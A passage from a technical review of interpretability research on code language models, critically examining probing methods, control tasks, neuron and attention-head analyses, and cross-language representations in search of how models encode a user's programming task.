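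Shuffling the labels would not expose the confounded probe, though. The probe would score about 50% on shuffled labels and 100% on the real ones, as a valid probe could. A bag-of-words classifier would reveal the problem by also scoring well, because the words "Python" and "Rust" appear in the prompt.

Control tasks address another problem, that a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and remembering their labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on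 the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the neural network is almost as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the model. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes when looking for intent. In the even and odd example, the researcher could give each kind of list a random label (prices "even", ages "odd") and see how well the probe learns those labels.

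*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity, arguing that giving each word a fixed random label creates an artificial task best solved by pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on the control task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about a probe than as a way to rank probes.

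Researchers can also design a control around a confound they already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might have been detecting only a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed it. For code, researchers can shuffle the task labels within each language. In the confounded set, every Python request has the same label, so this shuffle changes nothing. The control probe scores 100%, like the real probe, and the resulting selectivity of zero alerts the researcher to the confound.

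To control for a numeric confound such as prompt length, Di Cicco subtracted its linear effect from every dimension of the hidden state before training his probe. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. This method removes only the linear effect of the confound he identified. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds a probe on an untrained version of the same network, which shows how much a probe can read from a model that has learned nothing.

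### Four tests for a claim to have found intent

1. A probe can decode the property from wordings it has not seen. It should beat bag-of-words and shuffled labels on phrasings that researchers held out entirely, preferably including some by other authors.

2. The property holds when the expression changes. A probe trained on Python requests should work on Rust requests and the other way round. The same applies to other aspects of expression, such as a loop and a comprehension, or meaningful and misleading names.

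3. Altering the property changes the program as predicted. If a researcher replaces "even" with "odd" in the hidden states, the program should return 5 for the list 3, 8, 5, 2, and it should still be in Rust if the request said Rust. Before intervening on hidden states, it makes sense to check that the model responds to the request itself. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) does this with paired changes to the tests in the prompt, over 710 tasks and five models. Swapping hidden states between two prompts is easiest if both have the same number of tokens, which is why Abdelsalam and colleagues aligned theirs.

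4. The model's default output uses the property. An intervention can push a hidden state further than any ordinary request would, so a direction may change the program when a researcher adds it and still play little part in normal use. The researcher therefore also needs unaltered runs, to see whether the program does what the probe decoded, and runs with the direction removed, to see whether the program then loses the requirement. These can come apart: one of Kwon's models respected the wish for recognition in only 65% of its default replies, although his probe decoded the wish every time.

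## Finding where a model represents program structure and meaning

Before claiming to have found a representation of the user's task in a code model, a researcher needs to know how the model represents program text. Otherwise she might find neurons that respond to `for` loops and think they represent "largest even number", because most answers to that request contained a loop. Most research on the internals of code models studies how they represent programs, from grammar and brackets to what a program does as it runs.

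### Early probes for syntax trees

A parser turns source code into an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest. For `if n % 2 == 0`, the tree has a node for the `if`, a comparison beneath it, and the remainder operation beneath that. In 2022, several groups tested whether hidden states contain information about such trees. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues combined probes with an analysis of attention and tried to derive trees from the models' internals. In *AST-Probe*, Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues tried to recover trees from hidden representations. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, Troshin and Chirkova also included tasks about program meaning and examined which information survives fine-tuning.

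*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) ran 15 probing tasks on eight code models and on BERT, a model of ordinary language. Code models that used structural information during training represented code better overall, but BERT was competitive on some tasks, so a high score on those tasks is weak evidence that a model has learned much about programming. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) adds that the regularity of syntax can inflate a probe's accuracy. Later studies have mostly examined particular components of a model or compared probe results with a stricter control.

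### Attention heads for brackets and types

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) studies how CodeLlama-7b closes brackets. A typical prompt has a comment asking for the string 12 to be printed, followed by `print(str(str(12`. The model has to complete it with `)))`, which is a single token, so it must get the count right in one step. Of the 168 prompts, it correctly completed all those needing two or four closing brackets but only 76% of those needing three. It failed only on prompts with nine to eleven opening brackets.

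The researchers used the logit lens to see at which layer the right token emerged. This method converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. When the code needed two brackets, the right token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 of 32 and ranked first at layer 25. When the code needed three or four, the right token ranked first only in the final layers.

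Two attention heads, in layers 27 and 30, attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open, so both appeared to track how many calls were already closed. The layer 30 head promoted the right number of closing brackets, but the layer 27 head always promoted `))`, which helped when the answer was two and hurt otherwise. This failure resembles the third cause of a wrong program, where the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it correctly. However, the evidence comes from attention patterns and the logit lens, not from intervening on the heads.

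In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) switched off attention heads in StarCoder2 models of 3 to 15 billion parameters. The models performed completion tasks from real Java files, including closing brackets. The researchers trained a separate image model to recognise recurring attention patterns, then used those patterns to choose which heads to switch off. Switching off a few raised next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made it collapse. This shows that some heads do more harm than good on some completions, though it doesn't explain what each head computes.

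Heads can also connect a variable to its data type. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for heads that attended most strongly from a variable's name to the word giving its type. In each of three general language models, LLaMa 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, they found heads that did this for every example in Python, Java and Go. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to read the type from the residual stream after these heads, and tested each probe on the other languages. With LLaMa, accuracy was at least 95% for every combination of training and test languages, but with Pythia, a probe trained on Go was only 72% accurate on Java.

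Next, they disabled the heads and ran the same probes again. The table gives each probe's accuracy on the language it was trained on.

| Model | Python, before and after | Java, before and after | Go, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2 7B | 100%, 55% | 100%, 85% | 100%, 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100%, 30% | 100%, 95% | 100%, 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100%, 44% | 100%, 98% | 100%, 91% |

North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes could fall back on syntax, although LLaMa's Go probe clearly could not. They conclude that the models represent types independently of the programming language. But Python, Java and Go all use `int`, so these probes, like Gorgone and Carcassi's Java-trained probes, may only be detecting the written type name. North and colleagues also mention function scope (the part of a program where a name is valid) in their abstract, but they test only variable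 types and leave scope to future work.

### Feed-forward layers and clusters of tokens

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) examined these layers in CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, two code models with 2.7 billion parameters each. Each feed-forward neuron has a set of input weights, which they call a key, and activates when the hidden state matches that key. For each of a model's 327,680 keys, they collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most.

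Keys in early layers mostly responded to particular words, such as `frame` or `assert`. In the middle and late layers, some responded to broader themes. One key in layer 14 of CodeGen responded to mathematical functions and to a comment containing an equation, and another in layer 26 responded to code about images. There was no sharp boundary, since a key in layer 8 of PolyCoder already responded to different ways of reporting errors in Java. Some keys had no recognisable theme, as expected from research on polysemantic neurons.

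The researchers then set the keys associated with a chosen library or function to zero. CodeGen's accuracy at predicting what follows `np.`, the usual abbreviation for the NumPy library, fell from 61% to 41%, while its accuracy on other code fell from 62% to 58%. They take this to mean that knowledge is highly localised. Their Java results support that less well. After they removed keys for `.get(`, PolyCoder's accuracy on it fell from 48% to 24%, but its accuracy on other code also fell, from 80% to 69%. NumPy appeared somewhere in the top 50 examples for 114,020 of CodeGen's keys, more than a third of the total, so this is a loose criterion for associating a key with NumPy. Removing the same number of random keys would better show how much the selection mattered.

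Sharma and colleagues ran 30,000 code snippets through CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite and sorted the hidden states at each layer into 350 clusters, without choosing a property to look for in advance. They counted a cluster as aligned with syntax if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label in the syntax tree. In CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of the 350 clusters passed, but they covered only 36 labels, half of those available, so many clusters must have shared a label. A cluster of variable names would pass without showing that the model represents much about grammar.

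Fine-tuning CodeBERT changed its clusters. After the researchers trained it to label nodes of the syntax tree, 341 clusters passed and covered 76% of the labels. After they trained it to recognise programming languages, 295 passed and covered 13%, although this test drew its labels from all six languages in the task. So what researchers find in a model's last layer depends partly on what it was last trained to do.

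Some clusters had a theme that syntax does not capture. One contained `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, which the researchers labelled as mathematical operations. This label describes what the functions do, so it is closer to the task than a syntactic label, but `max` can appear in code for many different requests. A language model labelled most of the clusters, so the labels need the same caution as the names given to sparse autoencoder features.

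### Reading the state of a program as the model writes it

The studies discussed so far concern code as text. A program also has a meaning in a stricter sense, which is the sequence of states it passes through when it runs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a model can learn to represent these states even though its training text never includes them.

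Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick one up. Each training example consisted of five pairs of grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands. Each pair showed the world before and after the program ran, but none of the states in between. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, the trained model wrote a program that worked on all five pairs 92.4% of the time.

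Jin and Rinard ran each program command by command as the model wrote it, and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They trained probes to predict these three facts from the model's hidden states, averaged over all layers. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracy on the three facts. During the second half of training, the scores rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

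A probe could also score highly if the hidden states contained only the starting grids and the commands written so far, and the probe had learned to execute the commands itself. Hewitt and Liang's control task cannot rule this out, because its labels are random and a probe that had learned to execute commands would still fail to predict them.

Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, the commands for turning left and right swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command has a different meaning, so `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. They kept the same model, hidden states and programs, reran the programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the robot's new states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute them about as easily under the new meanings as under the original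 ones. If the model represents the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probes should do worse, because they have to work out the new state from the original one.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the probes did worse with the changed meanings, and worst with the adversarial ones. This supports the claim that the model represents something about the program's execution. The drop is small for the most powerful probe, which can compute more of the answer itself. The comparison also assumes that the new meanings are inherently no harder to predict than the original ones, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge that some sets of programs may be easier under one version of the meanings than another.

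They also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two commands ahead, to test whether the hidden states contain information about commands the model has not yet written. They compared these probes with a rule that is given the exact current state and predicts that it won't change.

| Predictor | One command ahead | Two commands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 75.1 | 72.5 |
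| Probe with two hidden layers | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Rule that the state stays the same | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the probe with two hidden layers beat the rule, and it did so only when predicting two commands ahead, by less than 2 points. However, the rule has the advantage of knowing the current state perfectly, and the probes' scores decline more slowly than the rule's. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes what it "*intends* to say". The evidence for this conclusion is thin, and the conclusion concerns the model's own plan rather than what a user wants.

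The probe may be detecting information about the requested outcome that the model has carried forward from the examples, rather than a plan for the next two commands. The prompt already contains the five final grids, and near the end of a program the state two commands ahead is often the final one. Information about the outcome would be more relevant to user intent than such a plan, but this experiment doesn't distinguish the two. The experiment also used a small model trained on straight-line programs, so it provides little evidence about how a large model handles a request in English.

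### Counting neurons for grammatical constructs

The most systematic survey of syntax comes from two papers by Piotr Wilam. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) developed the method on a small eight-layer Python model whose developers designed it so that most of its feed-forward outputs are exactly zero. *What, Where, and How* then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. That study covers 58 Python concepts: 24 constructs, such as `for` and `import`, and 34 built-in names, such as `print`.

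The concept prompts for `for` contain real loops that vary in their variable names, surrounding code and the object they loop over. The checker prompts contain the keyword without a real use of it. *CSP-Atlas* places it in a string, a comment, a longer name, a dictionary key or a printed message. The checker prompts for `break`, for example, include `x = 42 # break` and `breakdown_count = 5`.

Wilam runs each prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and records the output of every feed-forward layer at the last token. He uses "neuron" for one number in this output. That differs from the usual meaning, an entry in the longer vector inside the layer. A neuron counts as active if the size of its output exceeds a threshold. The neurons active across all the concept prompts form one set, A, and those active across the checker prompts form another, B. Each set is a mask, a yes-or-no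 list covering all the neurons in a layer. The main measurement is the share of A that is not in B:

concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

Suppose 200 neurons are active for real `for` loops, and 150 of them are also active when the word `for` is in a comment or string. The other 50 respond only to the loops, so the concept fraction is 50/200, or 0.25.

Wilam divides the results into "what", "where" and "how". "What" is the ranking of concepts by concept fraction. He compares the two models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, so the models are moderately similar in which constructs get neurons of their own.

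"Where" is the layer with the highest concept fraction, and here the two models differ.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 |
| Peak layer, Python | about 19 | 6–7 |
| Peak layer, Rust | about 17 | 6–7 |
| Average concept fraction, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Average concept fraction, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| Average sharing between Python and Rust | 0.199 | 0.387 |

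The gap casts doubt on any general claim that code models handle syntax in their early layers. A researcher who finds a useful layer for a probe in one model should therefore repeat the search for each new model.

For six simple Python statements that contain no nested code, including `import`, `break` and `pass`, the number of active neurons changes with depth differently in Qwen and DeepSeek. In Qwen, it peaks sharply and early, at layers 2 and 3, while in DeepSeek it stays near zero until layers 10 to 12 and then rises steadily.

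Rust constructs had two to three times the concept fraction of Python ones in both models. The ratio was largest for constructs with low fractions in Python, at 7.2 for `return` and 5.1 for `for`. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes the role of these words more distinctive.

To measure sharing between the languages, Wilam paired seven kinds of construct, such as Python's `def` with Rust's `fn`. For each pair, he divided the number of shared concept-only neurons by the size of the smaller set, and counted the pair as sharing if the average over layers was above 10%. All seven pairs passed in DeepSeek and six in Qwen, where function definitions reached only 3.8%. The overlap between loops was 52.5% in DeepSeek and 34% in Qwen. But larger sets overlap more by chance. If one set contains 30% of all neurons, it will on average contain 30% of a random second set. The 10%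 cutoff doesn't adjust for this, so some of DeepSeek's higher sharing could come from having larger sets.

### How much the threshold decides

The ranking of concepts in the small sparse model changed little with the threshold and was stable across nine combinations of settings. Activations in this model can be exactly zero, which gives a natural distinction between active and inactive neurons. Some counts are still very small, however, and the headline result, that 62.5% of the strongest neurons for the six simple statements respond only to the construct, refers to 10 neurons out of 16. The prompts covered 1,276 pairs of construct and built-in name. Wilam describes these as every combination of 43 and 63, but that would be 2,709 pairs.

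Qwen and DeepSeek are dense models, and few of their activations are exactly zero. Wilam tried three thresholds for counting a neuron as active. At 0.001, almost every neuron counted. At 0.1, the concept fractions were close to zero. At 0.5, a pattern appeared, and he used that value for the rest of the study. A threshold chosen because it produces a pattern needs support from nearby thresholds or new prompts.

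Using a single threshold for every layer is an even bigger concern for the "where" result. Suppose the typical output is 0.05 in an early layer and 5 in a late one. Hardly any neurons pass the 0.5 threshold in the early layer. In the late layer, nearly all of them pass (the mask is saturated) for both concept and checker prompts, so A and B are almost identical and the concept fraction is close to zero whatever the model represents. Wilam reports that Qwen's masks approach saturation in late layers. The peak may therefore partly mark the depth at which outputs grow past 0.5.

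Wilam treats the peak as a property of the model mainly because it falls at similar layers for Python and Rust. But the size of a layer's outputs is also mainly a property of the model, so an explanation based on output size predicts the same agreement. In DeepSeek, the peak at layers 6 and 7 comes before the six simple statements have many active neurons, so their fractions there are based on small counts. Counting the top 5% of outputs in each layer as active, instead of everything above 0.5, would show how much of the gap between the models remains.

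His linear probes, by contrast, identified Python constructs in Qwen with 97.6 to 99.7% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The masks therefore show where information about a construct is concentrated in neurons with large outputs, not where it becomes available. They can also miss a construct that the model spreads over many neurons if none of those neurons passes the threshold.

The rank correlations have a weakness too. The 34 built-in names had very low concept fractions in both models, which alone would produce some agreement across the 58 Python concepts. Among the constructs, the results for the two models partly differed. In Qwen, the six simple statements had an average concept fraction of 0.314 and the other constructs 0.090, whereas in DeepSeek the averages were 0.144 and 0.151. The Rust correlation is more convincing, because the groups of Rust concepts had similar averages.

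Wilam also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output, though only for Python in Qwen. He set the concept-only neurons to zero and measured the change in the target token's probability. A construct passed if the probability fell more on concept prompts than on checker prompts, and if this gap was larger than the one produced by removing an equal number of random neurons. `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` passed clearly, two other constructs passed narrowly, and `break` failed. The effects were small, about 5% of the token's probability for `import`. For `try`, removing random neurons changed the gap more than removing the chosen ones did, but in the opposite direction. This is some evidence that the neurons have a function, but not enough to validate the whole atlas.

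Finally, two models are too few to show which differences are typical. Qwen has later peaks and less sharing between languages than DeepSeek. Wilam sees two coherent processing styles and predicts that these properties will go together in a third model. But any two models would differ in some way, as he acknowledges, and training data, architecture and random starting values could all have contributed. He also found a cluster of nine Rust terms related to types and traits in Qwen but not in DeepSeek. This result needs testing on new data, because he proposed the grouping after clustering the same data he used to test it, which makes a low p-value easier to obtain.

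Even if all these results hold up, "what" refers to which grammatical constructs get dedicated neurons. Wilam says the task determines this, but by "task" he means predicting tokens in a given programming language. His prompts are pieces of code that contain no requests. If `largest_even` and its counterpart for odd numbers are written as loops, both contain the same `for`, `if` and `return`, so the atlas would list the same constructs for both, although the programs carry out different tasks.

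## Testing whether the task is held apart from the programming language

Researchers can also look for the task by keeping it fixed and switching the programming language from Python to Rust. Most of the grammar changes, so whatever stays the same inside the model might represent the task.

A model could handle Python and Rust requests in at least two ways. It might work out the task in a form that doesn't depend on the language, then write the code in whichever language the person named. Or it might have learned "largest even number in Python" and "largest even number in Rust" as separate tasks with little in common. The first would make user intent much easier to study, because a probe or intervention developed on Python requests would also work on Rust ones.

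### Reading hidden states as words

The logit lens, which Miller and colleagues used to study closing brackets, scores every token in the vocabulary against a hidden state from an intermediate layer. It uses the model's own output matrix, which has one column per token:

token scores = normalise(hidden state) × output matrix

For example, suppose that, ignoring normalisation, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "even" with column (1, 0), "for" with (0, 1) and "{" with (−1, 0). The scores are 2, 1 and −2, which give probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. A researcher would conclude that the hidden state is closest to "even". The method needs no training, but it can describe a hidden state only in terms of tokens. If a layer represents something that no token expresses, the list of tokens will be uninformative or misleading.

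*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they translated code. The researchers used 581 snippets from GeeksforGeeks, a website with solutions to the same problems in several languages. Each snippet was available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, giving 21 language pairs. Each prompt showed four translated examples and then a fifth snippet to translate. At every layer, the researchers checked whether the ten most probable tokens were English words, keywords from any of 22 programming languages, or both.

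Neither group had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Both rose sharply from about layer 15 and for a while were more probable than the correct next token, then declined as the correct token became more probable. English words were the most common, followed by the programming languages taken together. The most common individual programming language was the one the model was translating into, followed by C++ and C#. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a `for` loop from Java into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. Intermediate layers gave words such as `until` and `through` where the dots belonged. These words are close in meaning to the dots but are not keywords in either language.

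This suggests that the model represents the meaning of a construct before its syntax. But a range is only a small part of a program, and the prompts contained code to translate rather than a request.

Kargaran and colleagues also measured the share of snippets whose two versions resembled each other more than either resembled any other snippet. This share rose through nearly all the layers and averaged about 0.9 shortly before the last one. If the model worked out a task in the middle layers and then wrote it in a particular language, one would expect the resemblance to fade earlier. The snippets also had the same variable names and mostly the same comments in every language, which could produce much of the resemblance.

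### Neurons for one language and layers for all of them

To find neurons specific to a language, Kargaran and colleagues recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active on text in 11 programming languages and English. They then calculated the entropy of each neuron's rates, which measures how evenly its activity is spread across the languages. A neuron that is active on half of all Rust tokens and hardly any other tokens has low entropy, so it counts as specific to Rust.

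Switching off about 400 neurons selected for each language in Llama 3.1 mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language. When the researchers switched off more, Java and C# remained hard to separate from the other languages. In CodeLlama, English was the only language clearly harmed more than the others when its neurons were switched off. Most of the selected neurons were in the lowest layers, but those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the top three layers, where the model determines its next token.

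*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports that this entropy measure works poorly on code. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons the measure selected for Java slightly improved the model's Java, and removing those it selected for Python hurt JavaScript more than Python. The researchers instead scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in the neuron would have on the model's prediction error. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other and ranks in the top 1%.

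They switched these neurons off in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked the models to solve programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed the tests.

| Model | Neurons removed | Result in that language | Same number of random neurons removed | Result in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,656 for Python | 46.3 to 7.9 | 37.8 | JavaScript, 40.9 to 9.2 |
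| Llama | 315 for Go | 34.8 to 4.3 | 32.9 | Python, 46.3 to 44.5 |
| Qwen | 9,400 for Python | 76.8 to 43.9 | 54.9 | JavaScript, 98.2 to 97.0 |
| Qwen | 6,110 for Go | 71.3 to 4.3 | 58.0 | Python, 76.8 to 71.3 |

Removing 315 neurons from Llama nearly eliminated its ability to write working Go, but it could still solve almost as many problems in Python as before. One explanation is that the model represents each task separately from the language and lost only the part that writes Go. However, a model with separate solutions for Go and Python would show the same pattern.

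The researchers also identified neurons that score highly in all five languages. Removing these neurons reduced every result to zero in both models, whereas removing the same number of random neurons did not. The models evidently need these neurons to write any working program, but they would also need neurons that track variable names, so this result does not show that the neurons represent the task.

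The study's search for "concept layers" is more relevant to the task. The researchers compared hidden states for each function with those for a copy whose variables had random names. They also compared hidden states for solutions to the same problem in different languages, and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the syntax tree node that each token belonged to. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen, and the probe was least accurate within those ranges, at layers 9 and 36 respectively. The researchers call these ranges concept layers because programs with the same function have similar hidden states there, while syntax is harder to decode from them.

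These similarity scores are averages over matching programs only, so a high score could also come from a layer that makes all programs look alike. The researchers changed names and languages in separate experiments, so the Python and Java solutions may still have shared names. Changing both at once would be a stricter test.

Another of their experiments partly addresses the first concern. They used the hidden states to detect clones, which are programs that do the same thing with different code. They counted two programs as clones if the similarity of their hidden states exceeded a cutoff chosen on separate data. The best layers fell within the ranges already identified. The F1 score, which combines the share of clones found with the share of reported clones that are real, was 0.82 for Llama and about 0.86 for Qwen. Asking the models directly gave 0.68 and 0.77. These layers must therefore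 contain information that distinguishes some programs by what they do.

The study's other two applications gave smaller and less consistent gains. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only the parts of Llama that contained neurons for a chosen language and compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model. Their method raised Python performance from 36% to 46%, while LoRA raised it to 42%. On JavaScript, however, their method reached 44% and LoRA reached 52%. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 problems per language. The two methods would then differ by about two problems on Python and four on JavaScript. Their method had a clearer advantage in preserving performance in the other languages, which fell by 2.6% on average, compared with 7.0% for LoRA.

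In the second application, they trained Llama to summarise Python and Java code and then Ruby code, changing only the concept layers and those above them. This produced better Ruby summaries than the same training applied to a broader set of layers, but slightly worse summaries of Go and PHP.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models bring different kinds of input into a shared space in their intermediate layers, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a hub connecting what we see, hear and read. For a text A in two languages and an unrelated text B, the hypothesis predicts:

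similarity(A in language 1, A in language 2) > similarity(A in language 1, B in language 2)

This comparison with an unrelated text provides the baseline that the concept-layer scores lack. English and Chinese translations passed this test in four models, most clearly in the middle layers. The hypothesis also predicts that hidden states in the shared space will be close to words in the language that dominates the model's training data.

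The evidence from code is much narrower, since it consists of Python examples in Llama-2. At 6,923 commas in Python code, most of them between list items, the logit lens gave "and" a higher probability than the actual next token in the middle layers. "Or" and "not" had lower probabilities than "and". The researchers also looked at 540 function arguments. Until the final layers, the hidden state before an argument tended to be closer to the argument's name than to the value the program used. In `range(0, n)`, for example, the first argument has the value `0` and is named `start` in Python's documentation.

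They then intervened on 159 calls of the form `range(n)`. At the opening bracket, they added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" to the hidden state at layer 17. With a strong enough intervention, 67% of the calls became `range(0, n)`. This is causal evidence that a direction taken from English words can affect Python code. But `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` produce the same numbers, so the intervention changed the expression without changing the task.

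The most relevant comparison for user intent would be between a function and a description of what it should do. Wu and colleagues considered this comparison but found that functions and their specifications often correspond too loosely to have similar hidden states. A request and a finished program may therefore not have similar hidden states even in a model that has a semantic hub.

### Moving a concept between human languages

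In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to separate a concept from the language the model expresses it in. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of word-translation prompts, each prompt with five examples. The source prompt might ask the model to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt might ask it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, across 200 pairs of prompts.

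| Layer patched | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle layers, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. The model appears to determine the output language a few layers before it retrieves the concept. The researchers then patched the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, so the patch had transferred the concept without its output language.

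This result still allows two explanations. The patched state might contain a concept that is independent of language, or it might contain the German word for "book", which the model then translates into Chinese. To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states from source prompts in five input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

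average state = concept + average of the language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, averaging should blur the concept and make translation worse. It made translation better, and the same happened in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Averaging over different example prompts while keeping the languages fixed did not help, so the improvement was not just a matter of reducing noise. The concepts were simple, however, and a word such as "book" requires much less of the model than a program with several requirements.

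Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using circuit tracing, a method it published in 2025. Researchers approximate the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to every later layer. They then draw an attribution graph of how strongly the active features influence one another and the next token. Willison (2025) reports in a blog entry, *27th March 2025*, that Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

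*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) investigated what produces this sharing by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active across languages, while those in the early and late layers were more language-specific. The researchers could suppress one output language and substitute another by changing a small set of language features in the final layers. None of this work involved programming languages.

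### Function vectors and task vectors

A model can often work out a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. Researchers compute a function vector by averaging certain activations over many such prompts. They then add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples to test whether the model still does the task. A task vector serves the same purpose, but researchers usually get it by copying a hidden state from the end of a prompt with examples.

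Researchers could use these vectors to test directly whether a model shares a representation of a task across programming languages. They could compute a function vector from Python examples that select the largest even number, then add it to the model's activations on a Rust prompt that doesn't say what the function should do. If the model then wrote Rust code to select the largest even number, the vector must have carried the task from Python to Rust.

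Rahman, Guha and Menon tested function vectors on code in *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability*, though not across languages. They asked Llama-3 8B whether snippets of parallel code needed more synchronisation to avoid a data race, a bug in which parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Of 262 snippets, the model classified 149 correctly without examples and 212 with eight. Without examples, adding the function vector raised the number to 172, while adding random noise lowered it to 139. The vector therefore provided about a third of the benefit of the examples. However, the model only had to answer yes or no about existing programs, not write one.

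### What closeness to English leaves open

A sceptic could accept all the measurements on code and still deny that they reveal a shared task. Many programming keywords, such as `for`, `while` and `return`, are also English words. An English dictionary also covers far more of a model's vocabulary than the keywords of any programming language, so even ten random tokens would contain more English words than Rust keywords. C++ and C# are prominent for a similar reason, since Kargaran and colleagues note that these languages have some of the largest keyword sets.

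Training data could explain the remaining closeness to English. When Wu and colleagues gave English text to Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese. So a model may be close to English because it was trained on so much English. This doesn't rule out a shared representation. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on German, French, Arabic and Chinese, without any English, and its middle layers had the same pattern of shared features. Closeness to English is therefore poor evidence for or against a shared representation.

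Neurons that respond to loops in both Python and Rust, such as those behind Wilam's overlap figures, would increase any measure of sharing even if they didn't help distinguish even numbers from odd ones. To represent the task, the shared part has to change when the task does. Clone detection comes closest to showing this, but two unrelated programs usually differ in their constructs, in their names and in what they do. A harder test would use programs that differ only in whether they use `== 0` or `!= 0`.

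These objections seriously weaken the evidence from the logit lens and from counting neurons. They don't apply to the patching result, which shows that a concept can be moved between languages and affect the output. It is still unknown whether a programming task can be moved between programming languages in the same way as the concept "book".

### Patching a task from Python into Rust

A researcher could answer this by adapting the translation experiment to the even and odd requests:

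1. She checks that the unaltered model can write correct programs for both tasks in both languages.
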